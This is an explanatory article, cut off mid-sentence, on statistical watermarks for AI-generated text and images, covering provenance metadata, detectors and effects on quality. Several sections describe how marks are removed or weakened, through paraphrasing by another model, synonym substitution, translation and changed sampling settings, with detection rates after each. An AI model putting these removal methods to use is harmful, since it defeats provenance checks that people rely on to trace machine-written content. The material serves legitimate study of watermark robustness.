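# Watermarking AI Output: Statistical Marks as a Tool of Provenance and Governance

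## What a watermark on AI output is, and how it differs from labels, signatures and detectors

A watermark on AI output is a statistical pattern, which people cannot see or hear, that a provider places in text, images or sound while a model generates them. Anyone who holds the pattern's secret key can later test a passage or file and estimate how likely it is that the provider's model helped produce it. Google marks the text of its Gemini models. Anthropic now marks the text of its Claude models worldwide, and OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text in the European Union, where a legal duty to mark AI output took effect in August 2026.

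### What a mark can show

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a positive test means only that Claude probably had some involvement with the text. The test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. If a doctor writes a report in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the mark throughout because Claude supplied every English word, although the findings and reasoning are the doctor's. If a student asks Claude for an essay and then rewrites every sentence in her own words, the result carries no mark. When Claude only proofreads a text, the mark can appear only in the words it corrected, which may be too few for the test to detect. A mark also does not settle who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it, as OpenAI tells its users, and neither company's mark identifies the user.

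A negative test supports even less, and does not prove that a person wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists reasons why Claude's text may carry no detectable mark: the passage is very short, someone has paraphrased it or mixed it into other writing, or it came from a model that did not yet support marking. With some older Claude models, developers can also weaken the mark by changing the settings that control random choice. The text may also come from another company's model, whose mark the test would miss because each provider's key detects only that provider's pattern.

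### Tokens, chance and the key

Most of these limits come from the way a language model produces text. The model works in **tokens**, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random from this **next-token distribution**, choosing likelier tokens more often. In Anthropic's example, "overcast" and "grey" are both good candidates to follow "The weather today was cold and…", while "sugary" is a very poor one. A random number decides between the good candidates, and either would suit the reader equally well.

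**Entropy** measures how much choice the model has at a given step. For candidate tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. If "overcast" and "grey" each had a probability of one half, the entropy would be 1 bit. After "2 + 2 =", the model might give "4" a probability of 99% and some other token the remaining 1%, for an entropy of about 0.08 bits. A watermark can act only where there is some entropy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who devised an early scheme at OpenAI in 2022, gave this answer in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* to a commenter who joked that a watermark would turn "2+2=4" into "2+2=5".

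Computer code is a less clear case. Anthropic and OpenAI say it is harder to mark than prose because much of it has to be exact. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy, and points to variable names, spacing and the choice between "c=a+b" and "c=b+a". These views are compatible because such small choices add up over a whole program, but a five-line snippet has few of them.

The **key** is a secret number that fixes the pattern. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Meta's paper on its own watermark, describes the usual construction. A mathematical function takes the key, the last few tokens (three, in Meta's tests) and a candidate for the next token, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The same inputs always give the same number, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key, which is what *pseudorandom* means. During generation, these numbers replace the ordinary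 random number generator in choosing the next token. The detector later recomputes the numbers for the tokens in the text and checks whether they are higher than chance would explain. It needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities.

Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. No player gains or loses by this, but someone who knows pi could later recognise the digits in a list of the moves. A watermark is *distortion-free* if, averaged over keys, it leaves the next-token distribution unchanged.

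Detection is a statistical test that can flag unmarked text or miss marked text. The detector computes a score for the passage and reports a mark if the score exceeds a threshold. The **false positive rate** is the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly reports as marked. The **detection rate** is the share of marked texts that it finds. A detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate, because a stricter threshold lowers both. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI published detection rates of about 80% for passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and about 95% for 400 tokens, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Those passages were about psychology, which allows much freedom of wording, and the rates for mathematics were substantially lower. OpenAI ran a separate test on prompts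 covering many topics in all 24 official EU languages. At the same target false positive rate, and before any strengthening of the mark, detection rates ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish.

At a 1% false positive rate, the share of flags that are false depends on how common marked text is. Suppose somebody tests 10,000 short passages with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts at that rate. If 1,000 of the passages carry the mark, the detector finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so about one flag in ten is false. If only 100 carry the mark, it finds 80 and wrongly flags 99, so more than half of the flags are false. A cautious user would set a stricter threshold and accept more misses. In Meta's test on 6,000 questions in five languages, TextSeal found 63.3% of the marked answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

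A watermark has the statistical advantage that its designer can calculate the false positive rate in advance instead of estimating it from samples of human writing. This is possible because the pseudorandom numbers behave like chance on any text written without the key. Sander and colleagues checked their calculation on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, and the observed rate never exceeded the calculated one.

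### Marks on output and marks on models

The word "watermark" comes from papermaking. In the late thirteenth century, Italian mills bent wire into their paper moulds, and the thinner paper over the wire showed the maker's sign when held to the light. In the 1990s engineers adopted the term for faint changes to the pixels of digital images, mostly to protect copyright. The first text watermarks edited finished sentences, for example by swapping synonyms, and held up poorly under further editing. Marking text during generation became practical only with language models, which already make a weighted random choice at every token.

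Researchers also use the term "watermarking" for marking a model itself so that its owner can prove that somebody has copied it. Yusuke Uchida and colleagues published an early method in 2017. The owner picks a secret string of bits and a secret matrix, then adds a term to the training objective that adjusts the weights of one layer (the numbers the network has learned) until multiplying them by the matrix yields the string. To check a suspect copy, the owner repeats the multiplication and looks for the same string. This requires access to the weights, which somebody who has stolen the model is unlikely to provide. Later methods therefore put the mark in the model's behaviour. The owner trains the model to give odd, prearranged answers to a secret set of inputs, sends those inputs to the suspect service through its public interface, and counts how many of the prearranged answers come back.

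The two kinds of mark are connected. A company can train a cheaper "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", which is called distillation, and Sander and colleagues tested whether a watermark in the teacher's text leaves a trace in the student. They had a teacher with 14 billion parameters write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, once without a watermark and once under each of three schemes: TextSeal, Google's SynthID for text, and the scheme Aaronson devised at OpenAI. They kept only correct, well-formed solutions to problems the student could not already solve, about 2,000 to 2,400 for each version, and trained a student with 3 billion parameters on them. Then they fed the training texts back to the student, recorded the token it rated most likely at each position, and scored those predictions with the teacher's key.

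All three watermarks carried over to the student models. For TextSeal, with the best token weighting, the probability of getting such a high score by chance was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The watermarks also did not noticeably impair learning. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the students' scores rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, whether or not their training text was watermarked.

This is strong evidence that the trace exists, but only in one domain and with a small student. To use it against a real competitor, the owner would need the text the rival trained on, which a provider might have in its logs. The owner would also need to run the suspect model on that text position by position, and a rival that keeps its weights private could refuse to allow this.

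### Visible labels and signed records

The simplest way to disclose AI involvement is a **label**, such as a caption, banner or spoken notice. A label needs no key or software, and it reaches people who would never think to run a test. It is also the easiest form of disclosure to crop out or leave off. OpenAI tells customers that its watermarks do not replace any visible notice the law may require from them, since watermarks carry information for software to read.

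**Signed metadata** gives far more detail than either. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of software companies, camera makers, news organisations and online platforms, and the records that follow it go by the name of Content Credentials. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, defines the parts of such a record. In outline, the process runs as follows:

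1. The program or camera that makes a file writes a series of statements about it, such as which tool created it, when, and what edits followed. C2PA's term for these is *assertions*.
2. It computes a hash of the file's content, a short string of digits that comes out differently if even one byte changes, and includes the hash in the record. This ties the record to one particular file.
3. It gathers the assertions into a *claim* and signs the claim with a private cryptographic key. Assertions, claim and signature together form the *manifest*, which normally travels inside the file.
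4. Anyone with a C2PA tool can then find the manifest, verify the signature, confirm that the issuer's credential is still valid, and recompute the hash to see whether the file has changed since signing.

A reader of Content Credentials needs no secret key, unlike a text watermark's detector, which works only with the provider's. The result is also more specific. A sample in OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* shows an image's issuer (OpenAI OpCo, LLC), the model, the time of creation to the second, and that the signature is trusted. Because camera makers use the same standard, a record can also support the claim that a picture came from a camera, which no watermark on AI output can do.

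The record is easily lost, however, because it is stored beside the content. A screenshot creates a new file from the pixels on the screen, without the old manifest. Converting a picture to another format, or re-saving it in a program that ignores the standard, also drops the record. Many platforms drop it from every picture their users upload. If the manifest survives but someone has altered the content without signing the change, the hash no longer matches.

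The method fails altogether for pasted text, because copying a paragraph transfers only the characters, without a file that could hold a record. OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to PDFs exported from its tools, but copying a sentence out of such a PDF does not copy the credential. A mark that stays with text when it is pasted from a chat window into an email or an essay has to be in the choice of words.

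Images allow both methods. Google DeepMind's SynthID started with images and later covered voices, music, text and video. For images, the company trained two neural networks together. One changes pixel values across the whole picture by amounts too small to see, and the other is trained to detect the resulting pattern, even after changes such as cropping or compression. For audio, SynthID puts the signal in the sound itself, at a level listeners don't notice.

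OpenAI had attached C2PA records to its generated images since 2024, and in May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why it wanted both. The record holds more detail, but the watermark is in the pixels and can still show that an OpenAI tool made the image after a screenshot has destroyed the record. Heavy cropping or compression can defeat the watermark too, so OpenAI's public checking tool reports no conclusion about an image's origin when it finds neither signal.

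### Detectors that need no mark

Unlike the methods so far, a **post-hoc detector** doesn't need the provider's cooperation. It guesses from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2023, uses the fact that text sampled from a model tends to sit near a peak of that model's probabilities, so almost any small rewording makes it less likely. The method computes the log-probability of a passage under the model, has a second model produce many slightly reworded versions, and compares the original with their average. A large drop suggests machine text, whereas rewording human text can raise or lower its probability. The method needs the probabilities of the suspected model or a similar one.

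GPTZero, which the student Edward Tian released in January 2023, at first measured how predictable a text's wording was and how much that predictability varied from sentence to sentence. Today's commercial tools, of which Pangram is a leading example, mostly rely on classifiers, models trained on large collections of human and machine writing. Anthropic says such services detect verbal habits, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". One account of Pangram, quoted by a reader under Aaronson's post, traces these habits to the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to prefer some answers over others. According to that account, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest models to catch because they mostly imitated human writing in general.

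Early classifiers were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of the AI-written texts in its test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones, and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Detectors have since improved, so opinions formed then are out of date. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source classifier on human and machine passages of many genres and lengths, with text from several models. The commercial tools beat the open-source one. Pangram had close to zero false positives and misses, even on very short passages and on text disguised with "humanizer" software. It was the only one of the four that could hold false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

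That result weakens the case for the watermark when compared with OpenAI's 80% at 200 tokens, although the two tests used different texts, so the figures are not directly comparable. A good classifier also works on text from models whose makers add no watermark, including models that people download and run themselves. But its error rates are measured on past samples and may change with a new model or an unfamiliar kind of human writer, and a person wrongly accused because of it has no calculation to appeal to. The watermark's false positive rate follows from the mathematics of the key, whatever the style of the text, and a positive result points to one provider.

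Access to detectors also matters. OpenAI opens its text detector only to approved research and academic institutions, and Anthropic's is in private preview for some businesses and for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations. Aaronson's academic colleagues have been asking him how to check whether students use AI to cheat, and for now he mostly refers them to Pangram.

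## Aaronson's 2022 scheme at OpenAI and the systems built on it

In 2022 Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas at Austin, where he works on quantum computing, to spend a year on AI safety at OpenAI. That autumn he worked out a text watermark, which as far as he knows was the first proposed for a large language model. He never published a paper on it, and he says that by the time he sat down to write one, the field had already absorbed the scheme and moved beyond it. Google's and Anthropic's text watermarks descend from his idea, and Meta and Mistral use versions of his rule for choosing tokens.

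### How the scheme chooses a token

*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the second version of Meta's watermark, gives the rule in full. Let r be the pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 that the key assigns to a candidate token, and p the probability the model assigns to that token. The software computes r^(1/p) for every candidate and outputs the token with the largest result.

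Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" a probability of 0.3, and the key yields r = 0.5 for "overcast" and r = 0.9 for "grey". Then "overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.7), or about 0.37, and "grey" scores 0.9^(1/0.3), or about 0.70, so the software writes "grey". The exponent lowers the scores of unlikely words more than those of likely ones, so a word with a probability of 1% would need an r above 0.996 to reach 0.70.

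With this key and these preceding words, "grey" wins every time. Over all possible keys, however, it wins exactly 30% of the time, as the model intended. The proof takes three steps:

1. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is also the token with the smallest value of −ln r / p, because taking the logarithm and changing the sign reverses the order. In the example the two values are 0.99 for "overcast" and 0.35 for "grey".
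2. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that −ln r exceeds some number t is e^(−t). The chance that −ln r / p exceeds t is therefore e^(−pt), which is the exponential distribution with rate p.
3. Treat these values as finishing times in a race. The chance that candidate i finishes at about time t is pᵢe^(−pᵢt) dt, and the chance that every other candidate is still running is the product of their terms e^(−pⱼt). Since all the probabilities add up to 1, multiplying everything together gives pᵢe^(−t) dt. Adding this up over all t gives pᵢ.

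The scheme is therefore distortion-free for each single token. The guarantee weakens when a short sequence of tokens recurs within a text, as often happens in code, because the r values repeat and the choices are no longer independent. A provider can avoid this by using ordinary random numbers whenever a sequence recurs. The detector counts each repeated combination only once.

### How the detector scores a text

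The detector recomputes r for every token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In the example, "grey" contributes 2.30, whereas "overcast" would have contributed 0.69. In text written without the key, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token contributes 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high r. For a choice among n equally likely tokens, the average score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. A token with no alternative scores 1 on average, the same as a token in unmarked text, so it carries no signal. The average score is 1.5 for a choice between two equally likely tokens and about 2.08 for a choice among four.

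A hundred choices between two equally likely tokens would thus score about 150, while unmarked text of the same length would average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Unmarked text would reach 150 only about six times in a million. If only 20 of the 100 tokens involve such a choice and the rest are forced, the expected score falls to 110, which unmarked text often reaches by chance. The excess grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length, so detection would need about 2,500 tokens with this same mix to be as reliable as in the first case.

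The model's probabilities affect which token is chosen, but the detector does not use them to compute the score. Aaronson regards detecting the watermark without the probabilities or the prompt as, in some sense, the main technical problem his scheme solved.

### Why OpenAI kept the tool back

Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype of the watermark. In late 2022, Aaronson said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal, and that he hoped OpenAI would include it in future GPT releases. He wanted the watermark to make it harder to plagiarize, produce mass propaganda, or imitate someone's style to incriminate them, since most misuses he could think of required hiding GPT's involvement.

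OpenAI could instead have stored every output and checked suspect texts against the records. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but he saw two difficulties. The results could reveal how other people had been using GPT, and a match would mean little for text that GPT would produce for anyone, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

OpenAI's leadership decided against releasing the watermark. According to Aaronson, they worried mostly that customers would dislike it and switch to a competitor that did not mark its text. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that support his account. Willison (2024) quotes the main figures in his blog entry *4th August 2024*. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users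 that month. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, and 69% expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public that year. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, list three of them: people could remove the mark by rewriting the text, even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag many texts at ChatGPT's scale, and detection would disproportionately affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for help with their writing.

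The worry about losing users was reasonable for one company acting alone, although survey answers are weak evidence of whether people would leave. It would be much weaker if every large provider marked its text. The objection about rewriting would still apply, and Aaronson had conceded in his lecture that a second AI could remove the mark by paraphrasing. The concern about non-native speakers is easy to confuse with a known fault of post-hoc detectors, which have flagged such writers' own prose as machine-made. A watermark detector doesn't rely on style, so it should not make that mistake. But if a school treats every mark as evidence of cheating, a student who uses ChatGPT to correct her English is more likely to be accused than a fluent classmate who doesn't need that help.

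### What later schemes changed

Once the key is fixed, Aaronson's rule leaves no randomness in the answer. Anyone who sends the same prompt twice gets the same text back, which reveals that the model is no longer choosing words in the ordinary random way. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set a stricter standard, **undetectability**, which requires that no feasible computation can distinguish the marked model from the original without the key, even by comparing the answers to many prompts. Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, add that such a mark should be hard for an adversary to remove.

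Christ, Gunn and Zamir met their standard by leaving the start of each answer unmarked. The software writes this opening with ordinary random numbers until the text contains enough entropy to be practically unique. It then combines the opening with the key to compute the pseudorandom numbers for the rest, so two answers almost never share the same numbers. In the simplest version, rewriting the opening also prevents the detector from checking the rest.

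No scheme of this kind can reliably mark predictable text. Suppose a model gives one particular answer half the time, with or without a watermark, and the detector is allowed to flag that answer under at most 1% of possible keys. The detector can then recognise at most 2% of the marked copies (0.01 divided by 0.5). Detecting more would require accepting more false positives or changing how often the model gives that answer.

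Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues designed the scheme in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) to survive editing better than Aaronson's. In Aaronson's scheme each r depends on the preceding tokens, so if the software looks back three tokens, one replaced word can spoil its own score and the next three. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead take the random numbers in order from a long fixed list, which serves as the key. A replaced word then spoils only its own score, and the detector can realign the text with the list after someone inserts or deletes words. As *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) explains, the detector uses a permutation test to judge whether the text matches that key better than chance. Because the list is finite, the model's distribution stays unchanged only up to a certain amount of generated text.

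Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text replaces Aaronson's formula with a tournament. The software draws several candidates from the next-token distribution, and the same token may be drawn more than once. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number for each candidate, then pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher number in each pair. It repeats this with new numbers each round until one token remains. The detector recomputes the numbers for each token in the text and averages them.

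A single round with two draws shows why this doesn't change the probabilities. If "overcast" has a probability of 0.7, both draws are "overcast" 49% of the time, and exactly one is 42% of the time. Averaged over keys, "overcast" wins half of those mixed pairs, so it is chosen 49% + 21% = 70% of the time. SynthID-Text also has a setting that strengthens the signal by changing the distribution. Anthropic says its version for Claude changes only the source of randomness.

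OpenAI returned to text watermarks in October 2026 with textGrain, announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The new scheme limits how much the key reduces the randomness of the model's choices. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the mechanism. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with pseudorandom numbers, one row for each block. The key also selects one column. The software then shifts probability towards the cells with high numbers, while keeping the average of the columns equal to the model's own probabilities and letting the key remove no more than a set fraction of the token's entropy. It then uses fresh random numbers to draw the token from the probabilities in the selected column.

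With only two candidate tokens, each in its own block, and two equally likely columns, the result might look like this:

| Token | Column 1 | Column 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "overcast" | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| "grey" | 10% | 50% | 30% |

The original choice has 0.88 bits of entropy. After the key selects a column, an average of 0.73 bits remains, so the key removes about 17% of the entropy. Under Aaronson's rule, the key would remove all of it. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers under textGrain, but each token gives the detector less evidence.

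Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that this makes the mark harder to detect in heavily edited text. Their theorem covers texts of n tokens, as n grows, in which only a share n^(−a) of the tokens still follows the key and the model's freedom of choice shrinks as n^(−b). Aaronson's mark remains detectable if 2a + b is below 1, whereas textGrain's, with a fixed number of columns, requires a + b to be below 1/2. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, for example, only Aaronson's remains detectable. Because the theorem concerns very long texts, it doesn't show how large the difference is at a few hundred tokens. Rijo reports that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods, including SynthID for text, in OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI gave no figures for that comparison.

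### Whether marking spoils the writing

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 drew a different objection, that a watermark makes the writing worse. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, called the watermark an adulteration of Claude's text. In a follow-up, which readers quote under Aaronson's post, he doubted that anyone could put a detectable signal into the choice of words without affecting the meaning, and wrote that advocates would show examples if it were possible.

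Aaronson replied, with some heat, that Gruber had misunderstood how a model writes. The software draws one text from "a cloud of probabilities", so there is no original document for the watermark to spoil. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same case in his post *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good*. As Aaronson summarises it, almost any answer is one of an enormous number of about equally good ones, so a provider can choose among them without a user noticing. Another reader pointed out that AI companies almost certainly already use pseudorandom numbers to choose tokens, because they are faster to produce than truly random ones.

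The mathematics supports Aaronson and Mowshowitz on distortion-free schemes. Gruber's worry has more basis for the green-list watermark of 2023, which raises the probabilities of some tokens. One of Aaronson's readers traced Gruber's view to an explainer that demonstrated a scheme of that type. Gruber's request for examples was still fair, since a proof about a method cannot show that a company has implemented it correctly.

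In the largest test, Google served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. It found no statistically significant difference. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side in a separate study also saw no difference in quality. Nemecek and colleagues caution that Google ran the live comparison itself, published only totals, and used the setting that is mathematically expected to have no effect. The result is good evidence that the implementation works as designed, but ratings from ordinary chats could miss damage to specialised work such as programming.

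Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated one marked answer and two unmarked ones. They used a different random seed for the second unmarked answer to measure how much answers vary without a watermark. They also defined in advance what would count as no meaningful difference.

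On prose, both models stayed within those limits. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, fell by 0.3% on each. Changing only the seed raised it by 1.5% on Llama. A third model compared marked and unmarked answers, without labels showing which were marked, and rated most pairs as ties. With each tie counted as half a win, marked answers won 50.1% of comparisons on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama.

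Users worried most about code, where the results were less uniform. On 364 programming problems with ten attempts each, Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, a drop that chance would not easily explain. One possible cause is repeated token sequences, which are common in code and weaken the guarantee, but the experiment did not test this.

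The mark was barely detectable in code. Given one marked and one unmarked program, the detector would score the marked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For prose the figures were 78% and 82%. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. On this evidence, programmers have little reason to worry about the mark, but a provider that must make its code recognisable has a harder problem. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on Claude, because the company has not released matched answers with and without the watermark. Anthropic reports that its internal testing found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

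Watermarking makes repeated answers to a prompt more alike, a drawback that tests of single answers cannot reveal. Under Aaronson's original rule with a fixed key, a researcher who generates a hundred solutions from one prompt to keep the best would get a hundred copies of one solution. Later schemes restore some of the variety, but their watermarks are harder to detect. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy its key removes.

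Some schemes make this trade more efficiently than others. The first TextSeal used two keys and chose between them at random for each token. Its detector had no way to identify which key applied, so it averaged both scores and lost part of the signal. TextSeal2 merges the keys' numbers into one and adds fresh random noise. In Meta's test on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the detection rate for 200-token answers from 81% to 91%, at equal variety and a false positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-Text reached 89%.

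Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, restores variety by choosing one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, so a repeated prompt is usually answered using different pseudorandom numbers. In Mistral's tests, the detector found 91% to 95% of marked 256-token answers at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. In the same tests, marked answers to a repeated prompt were nearly as varied as unmarked ones.

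## The green-list watermark of 2023 and whether text marks survive rewriting

Much of the early research on text watermarks built on a method from the University of Maryland rather than on Aaronson's scheme. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues divided the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and made the model more likely to choose green ones. The detector counts the green tokens in a text.

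### How the green list works

The software repeats four steps for every token:

1. It uses the key and the previous token to start a pseudorandom number generator.
2. The generator sorts the vocabulary into two lists. A fixed share of the tokens, γ, is green and the rest are red.
3. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the model's raw score for each green token. After it converts the scores into probabilities, the odds of a green token against a red one are e^δ times what they were.
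4. It draws the next token from these new probabilities.

A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by about 7.4. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the probability of "grey" rises from 30% to 76%. The bonus changes much less after "2 + 2 =", where the model is 99% sure of "4". Even if "4" is red and the only alternative is green, the probability of "4" falls only to 93%.

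To test a text of T tokens, the detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens, G, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens in the text minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text. One example in the paper has 36 tokens and γ = 0.25, so an unmarked text should contain about 9 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The marked text contains 28, which gives a z of about 7.3 (the paper prints 7.4). Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of this result by chance at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, using the normal approximation, which is inexact for such a short text. The exact binomial probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is still negligible.

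A threshold of z = 4 corresponds to about 3 false positives in 100,000 texts. At that threshold, the detector found 98.4% of marked 200-token passages that a small model wrote from news prompts. Most of the passages it missed had low entropy, and in these the model was typically reciting human text it had memorised.

Unlike Aaronson's rule, the green list distorts the model's word probabilities even when they are averaged over all keys. If half the vocabulary is green, the average probability of "overcast" falls from 70% to about 65%, because the bonus helps the less likely word more. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the green list on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 81% to 76% and 74%, and its score on programming problems fell from 55% to 46% and 47%. These losses support Gruber's worry, at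 least for this design.

Code and set phrases carry little signal under either design. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a standard loop that adds up the numbers in a list. A person and a model would continue each one the same way, so the continuation is no evidence of who wrote it, and forcing a different token would produce an obvious mistake. Set phrases can also cause false positives. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name fifty times gains fifty green tokens. Counting each repeated combination once, as the detector for Aaronson's rule does, prevents this.

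### How much survives editing and paraphrase

Each changed token also spoils the scores of the next few tokens, so the signal weakens quickly as more tokens change. If the detector looks back three tokens and someone changes a random 10% of the tokens, about 66% of positions keep their signal (0.9⁴). If 25% of the tokens change, only 32% do, and the text would have to be about ten times as long as an unedited one to give equally strong evidence.

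In 2023, a detector could still find a green-list watermark after people had heavily paraphrased the text, although the detector needed 800 tokens on average at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Tests in 2026 produced much less favourable results.

OpenAI's textGrain weakens quickly when someone edits the text. In the China Science Daily article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for 400-token texts at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

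The Meta study *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested Aaronson's rule and the green list on answers averaging 360 tokens. The table gives the share of marked answers that the detector still found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The two-key version of Aaronson's rule is equivalent to Meta's original TextSeal.

| Watermark | After edits to 10% of words | After a model rephrased the text |
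|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's rule, one key | 98.5% | 29.6% |
| Aaronson's rule, two keys | 93.3% | 18.0% |
| Green list, one key | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Green list, two keys | 65.6% | 4.8% |

Aaronson's rule withstood light editing far better here than textGrain did in OpenAI's test. This fits Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's theorem on heavily edited text, but the two tests used different models, topics and methods of choosing replacement words, so the difference in watermarks may not explain the whole gap.

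Luan and colleagues also found that marks survive synonym substitution better than paraphrasing. VOW, their own version of the green list, looks back two tokens. After synonyms replaced 30% of the nouns, verbs and other eligible words, the detectors for VOW and the two older green-list versions still found over 85% of marked texts, given enough tokens, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. After paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 Turbo or the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, the VOW detector found fewer than 10%, and none of the schemes they tested remained reliably detectable. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, so cheap paraphrasers have been good enough to erase these marks for years.

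Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their scheme to survive editing, but in that study it stayed below 70% after the synonym test. Under the same scheme, the model's mathematics score fell from 81% to 2%, which should not happen with a distortion-free mark. The implementation or its settings may be at fault, so these results are weak evidence against the design.

Translation replaces every token, and Aaronson lists it among the easy ways for a text to lose its mark. OpenAI also warns that translation and truncation can cause missed detections.

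### Marks in the meaning of sentences

If rewording destroys a pattern in the tokens, a provider could instead put the pattern in the meaning of whole sentences, which rewording preserves. This is called a **semantic watermark**. *SEMFIELD* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) uses a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The secret key fixes a random direction in the space of these vectors. For each new sentence, the language model writes 64 candidates, and the software keeps the one that brings the sum of all the sentence vectors closest to the secret direction.

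The detector adds up the vectors of a suspect text, scales the sum to length 1 and measures how far it points in the secret direction. For text written without the key, this score follows a standard normal distribution, so the false positive rate can again be calculated in advance. A paraphrased sentence keeps roughly the same vector, so the score stays roughly the same. Reordering the sentences doesn't change the score, because the sum is the same in any order.

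Gumma and colleagues tested two versions on three small models and 500 news prompts. Detection averaged 88% to 90% across unedited text and four kinds of machine paraphrase, at a false positive rate of 1%. The best of twelve earlier schemes reached 78% to 82%, depending on the model. Even if the detector found every unedited text, it must have found an average of at least 85% of the paraphrased ones, far above the results for token marks.

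The drawback is that this method can generate up to 64 sentences to use one, which would be hard to justify for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Combining the two kinds of mark is a compromise that takes less computation. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) adds a semantic signal to SynthID-Text. This raised the average F1 score, which reflects both missed marks and false alarms, by 11.1% across four kinds of attack. Aaronson considers semantic marks promising, but notes that they lack theoretical guarantees.

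### The impossibility theorem

No design can be completely secure if a theorem by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, applies. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is one of the co-authors. They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. A *weak* watermark only has to withstand a stated set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. The theorem rules out strong watermarks under two assumptions:

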